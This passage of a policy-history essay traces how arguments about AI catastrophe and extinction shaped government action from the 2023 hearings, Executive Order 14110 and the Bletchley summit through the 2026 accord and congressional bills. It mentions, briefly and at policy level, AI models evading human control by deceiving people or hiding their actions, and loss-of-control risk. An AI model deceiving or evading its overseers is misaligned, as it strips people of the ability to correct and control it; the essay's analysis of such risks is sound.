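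Sunak quoted the same sentence on 26 October, but he was the only one of the three to discuss how likely extinction was. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, described losing control of AI as a possibility "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" and told people not to lose sleep over it. He argued that leaders had to act anyway because the consequences would be so serious, especially when the technology's own developers were warning them. This is closer to the stakes argument than to the likelihood argument, because the severity of the outcome makes up for its low probability. But his reasoning was the ordinary case for insurance and did not depend on 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. The measures he proposed were modest. Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and would not "rush to regulate" something that nobody yet fully understood.

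Other official texts of that autumn turned the danger into problems that governments already knew how to handle. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, and the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has the full text. Its eight guiding principles cover workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy as well as safety. The order also defines a class of large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, and gives three examples of how they might do so:

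- They could make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- They could find and exploit software flaws in a wide range of targets.
- They could evade "human control or oversight" by deceiving people or hiding what they are doing.

The last example is the worry about misalignment, expressed in the language of computer security. An official could act on it without believing that such a model would kill everyone. In notes on the order for the think tank CNAS (2023), Paul Scharre called all three dangers "somewhat speculative", although early signs in existing models suggested that later models might have these abilities.

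Two days after Biden signed the order, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or problems of control, and singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology. "Catastrophic" was a convenient word for a text that so many governments had to accept, because it could cover both human extinction and an attack on a power grid.

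| Date in 2023 | Source | Worst danger named | Likelihood or timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 May | Britain and three AI companies | "Existential threats" | Not given |
| 25 July | Blumenthal | Human extinction | About two years for the worst biological dangers |
| 13 September | von der Leyen | Extinction | A "narrowing window" in which to guide AI |
| 26 October | Sunak | Extinction | Unlikely, and no cause for lost sleep "right now" |
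| 30 October | Definition in Executive Order 14110 | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Not given |
| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | Catastrophic harm | "Especially urgent" to understand |

Officials had practical reasons to focus on narrower dangers than extinction. Governments already employ people to prevent cyberattacks and biological attacks, and a laboratory can test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen but not whether it would cause extinction. Officials can also make the case for preventing such attacks without defending a value of p(doom), because a probability that would sound alarmist for the end of humanity is enough to justify preventing an attack that kills thousands. But a government still needs some estimate of probability to use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on safety.

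### Witnesses and company leaders

The July hearing is the clearest example of expert testimony reaching politicians. Amodei divided the risks into present ones such as bias, longer-term ones in which autonomous models threaten humanity, and medium-term ones, which he focused on because they were both near and severe. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists to study whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and the models of 2023 could supply some of it, though unreliably. Amodei expected that models might be able to supply all of it within two or three years.

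This argument is about the likelihood of a catastrophe smaller than extinction, with a date inside a senator's six-year term. The senators could not check the forecast, which came from a company with an interest in the rules. The forecast has held up reasonably well. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give meaningful help to someone trying to make such weapons. Being unable to rule this out falls some way short of showing that the model could fill in every missing step.

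Bengio's forecast for human-level AI now ranged from a few years to a few decades, and he told the senators that the shorter end was "really worrisome" because it left too little time to prepare. He also estimated how much regulation could reduce the risk, which few advocates have done in front of legislators. He thought the right regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely. If that were even roughly correct, the case for regulation would be overwhelming at any published estimate of the risk. But Bengio did not show how he got this number, and he warned that people who ignored the rules would still be dangerous.

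Russell compared AI with nuclear power. Regulators once required reactor designs to have no more than one major core accident in 10,000 years, and the limit is now one in 10 million years. A 5% chance of catastrophe spread evenly over 50 years is equivalent to one catastrophe per 1,000 years, which is ten times the rate allowed by the old standard and 10,000 times the rate allowed by the new one. Like the pause letter, the comparison puts the burden of proof on developers, but it also gives regulators a numerical safety standard to require.

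Later in the hearing, Blumenthal simplified the witnesses' timelines, saying that everyone seemed to agree superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away. Amodei had given two to three years for biological misuse and thought that truly autonomous models would take longer, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio repeated that superhuman AI could be decades away. Blumenthal accepted the danger but not the best-known remedy, a pause, which he did not think would happen because companies were in a gold rush.

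In Britain, Sunak boasted of recruiting some of the most respected figures in AI. One was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had called for slowing the race to "God-like AI" in an April 2023 essay in the *Financial Times*. Two months later the government put him in charge of its £100 million taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. Advisers like Hogarth had more time to persuade officials than witnesses get in a hearing, but the government appointed them because it was already interested.

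### Funded fellows

Advocates also paid for staff. In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He described a network pushing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda, possibly at the expense of other worries and to the benefit of leading AI companies. In a summary for *Fortune*, Lazzaro (2023) called the network's influence covert.

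Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. Its founders had begun the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy and later moved it to their own legal entity. The New American, a magazine hostile to the network, reports this reply and Levine's denial that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

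A funder can shape a fellowship programme by paying for one on AI and biological risks instead of one on policing or welfare, even if it doesn't pick the fellows. Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* found fellows in all three Senate offices that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had asked to look into AI. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told Politico that this dense network was skewing the debate.

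The evidence of access to policymakers is stronger than the evidence of influence on them. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp cite a fellow whom Open Philanthropy's programme placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Schumer later chose Heinrich as one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI, and Müller and Spielkamp take this as a direct channel of influence. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, which is enough to explain why Schumer chose him and why a fellow interested in AI would want to work for him. Establishing influence would require finding a provision that a fellow wrote and that the senator would otherwise have left out.

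The fellowships show that the stakes argument can affect policy without appearing in it. Open Philanthropy had built up its work on catastrophic risks partly out of concern for the long-term future, but the officials who received free staff did not have to share that concern or even know about it.

### Public opinion

Blumenthal said in July that people in Connecticut and around the country kept using the word "scary" about AI. He would tell them about cures for diseases, but the science-fiction image of a machine out of control held their attention. A Reuters/Ipsos survey published the day after the May hearing found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. Neither the poll nor Blumenthal's conversations show how much voters cared, since a person can tell a pollster that AI is dangerous and then choose a candidate based on food prices.

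They also don't show that campaigners caused the fear. At the May hearing, Hawley said the senators could not have held it a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness". He was talking about ChatGPT. The pause letter and Yudkowsky's article in TIME were then less than two months old, and the Center for AI Safety had not yet published its statement.

### The charge of distraction

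Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported that experts complained after Sunak's speech that he was still too focused on speculative catastrophes and not enough on the harm AI was already doing. Dozens of critics made the same objection during 2023, usually without evidence that attention to one danger had reduced attention to the other.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to state the objection precisely enough to test it. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

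1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards the future.
4. It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The argument also has to assume that these effects draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that warnings about extinction caused this. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the warnings, and some of the extra money could pay for work on present harms. On the second effect, they point out that academics, politicians and people from charities also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, so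 readers may want to check the reasoning, but the point about ChatGPT is hard to dispute.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Zurich political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people worry less about present harms. In three experiments, they showed 10,800 American and British adults headlines about AI catastrophes, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it and no less worried about present harms, which concerned participants more throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry. It is less informative about legislators, who have limited staff and time for hearings.

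Even so, events in the United States in 2023 give the critics little support. Blumenthal and Hawley's first joint bill on AI would have let people sue companies for harm their systems cause. Other members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, election interference, privacy and workers' rights. The opening paragraph of Biden's order warned of fraud, discrimination and disinformation. The campaigners did not ask politicians to ignore these harms either. *US Senate Hearing ‘Oversight of AI’* (Aguirre, 2023), the Future of Life Institute's response to the July hearing, named discrimination and disinformation before catastrophic and existential risks.

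The Bletchley summit fits the criticism better. Three of its four planned discussions of risk concerned misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. Only the fourth dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. The British government said that other international bodies and national laws were already dealing with the issues in the fourth. That may have been true, but the summit still spent most of its time on the risks of frontier AI, and prime ministers rarely meet to discuss AI.

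Foundations kept funding work on present harms. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its previous grant. On the first day of the summit, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for similar work. AI safety still had a richer funder in Open Philanthropy, which alone had put $336 million into it, by Müller and Spielkamp's figures. Critics could fairly call this lopsided, but to call it a distraction, they would need to show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. A foundation that chose AI safety over pandemic preparedness, for example, would not have taken money from that work.

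### The charge that it helps incumbents

Other critics shared Ng's suspicion that large AI companies welcomed talk of extinction because it led to rules that smaller rivals could not afford. At the May hearing, Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Altman had asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models. Deborah Raji, a researcher on AI accountability, warned that only some companies could cope with licensing. She said licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further", The New American reported.

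Raji is right about the effect of many licensing schemes, but that doesn't establish that the companies raised the alarm to get one. Bengio and Russell, who had no AI company to protect, also told the Senate they supported licences. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against mass casualties and other catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Companies that had invented the danger to obtain regulation would have had good reason to support the bill. The three companies' opposition fits better with a preference for light or voluntary rules, which is also the second effect on Swoboda and colleagues' list.

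Müller and Spielkamp make a cleverer version of the charge. They argue that if superintelligence never arrives or stays under control, a company's profits are safe, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. An AI company can therefore express worry about extinction at no cost to its investors, while rules against biased hiring software would cost it money next year. This reasoning applies to public statements, but not to measures that the likelihood argument has been used to support, such as delaying a product that fails a safety test, which would also cost the company money next year.

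### The charge of hidden longtermism

Müller and Spielkamp, who work for AlgorithmWatch, argue that the likelihood argument still reflects the habits of thought of the people who developed it. They accept that future people matter, but they object to three things in how longtermists reason about AI.

Müller and Spielkamp argue that longtermists turn a guess into a premise. Someone assigns a probability to AGI, and soon everybody is discussing how to align it, as if citizens had no say in whether companies build it. This is a fair criticism of much of the writing on timelines, which treats the technology's arrival as inevitable. It applies less well to campaigners who want to prohibit superintelligence, as the Future of Life Institute proposed in October 2025, because a ban makes sense only if people can choose not to build it.

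Critics also object that these probabilities are falsely precise. The probability of human-level AI by 2030 comes from asking people what they think, not from repeated trials, as it would for a coin toss. This criticism weakens the likelihood argument more than the stakes argument, which barely depends on the exact probability. Still, governments often have to act on judgments of this kind, such as whether a hostile state will attack, and they are relying on a guess even if they don't state a number.

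Müller and Spielkamp's last objection is that a politician who puts preventing extinction first is taking a moral side, even though nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. They argue that this choice pushes aside moral views that don't add up benefits and harms across people, such as the view that nobody may violate a person's basic rights for the sake of a greater total benefit. It may also favour dangers with short causal chains that are easy to model. They describe a slower route to disaster in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and countries that can't cooperate fail to stop the next existential threat. They think this route is about as plausible as misaligned AI, but admit that showing longtermists have neglected such routes would take further research.

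None of the official texts of 2023 multiplied a risk by the number of future people it might affect, so the strongest form of the charge against longtermism, that an infinite future outweighs every present concern, does not apply to them. Longtermism still influenced which risks governments considered. Many of the people who persuaded governments to worry about losing control of AI had come to that worry through longtermism, and a different group of experts would have started with a different list of risks. This helps explain why governments heard this warning first, but it does not establish whether the warning is correct.

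### Paris and after

Policymakers did not keep using the vocabulary of 2023. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Nine days later, the expert panel that Sunak had proposed, chaired by Bengio, published its first full report. Its members disagreed about how likely people were to lose control of AI. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention, which was also Sunak's position.

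The report was meant for the successor to the Bletchley summit, which the French government hosted in Paris that February and had renamed the AI Action Summit. US Vice President J. D. Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not do enough on national security.

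Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Critics had feared that concern about extinction would crowd out work on bias, but the government dropped the word "extinction" and the work on bias at about the same time.

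The renamed institute also kept some of the research on control. In July 2025, it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund, on the grounds that present methods of controlling AI are "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow". The officials who had built up the institute since 2023 were still there testing models, which made it harder for the government to lose interest in the danger than if a prime minister had only given a speech about it.

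### The accord, the proposals and the bills of 2026

American policymakers returned to AI risk in 2026, first as a matter of national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that Executive Order 14409 creates a category of "covered frontier models" and treats them as tools with both civilian and military uses. The order expands the government's voluntary oversight of these models without requiring a licence or approval before release. It also directs prosecutors to give priority to cybercrime that uses AI. Some of the tasks it assigns resemble those in the order that Trump had rescinded. The argument for the order is about likelihood, but specifically the likelihood of a cyberattack.

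On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The name overstates the accord's content, since on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to meet minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Banks and chemical companies accept similar checks, and a government can ask for them because a product is hazardous, without taking a view on whether AI could cause extinction.

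Amodei asked for much more in November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing, to put evaluators inside the leading companies, and to let the government block dangerous training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait relies on the argument about pace that employees had made in "Pacing the Frontier". It makes sense only if AI is close to speeding up its own development, however many future lives are at stake.

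David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator would end up serving the companies it was supposed to control. Raji made the same objection in 2023 from the opposite end of the political spectrum. It has some force, because a company with billions in revenue can accommodate resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor could. But the rules would apply to frontier companies, not start-ups, and the waiting period would most affect whichever company had the strongest model, which has often been Anthropic.

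"The strongest AI bills yet", published by Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. They differ in who bears the burden of proof and what must be proved. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and would leave stricter state laws in place.

| Proposal | Distinctive measure | Argument it relies on |
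|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards; the regulator can block a dangerous model | Some models may be dangerous, and the government should find out which |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | Developers should show that a model is safe |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Capabilities may outrun control |

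A legislator who accepts the likelihood argument could support all three measures without valuing people who do not yet exist. Liability for a model's unintended actions depends on a disaster being limited enough that someone survives to sue. Only the limits on the growth of capabilities are aimed mainly at the scenario that Amodei and the employees fear. But most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If AI is as close to automating its own research as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" believe, the limits could take effect after the acceleration they were meant to prevent.
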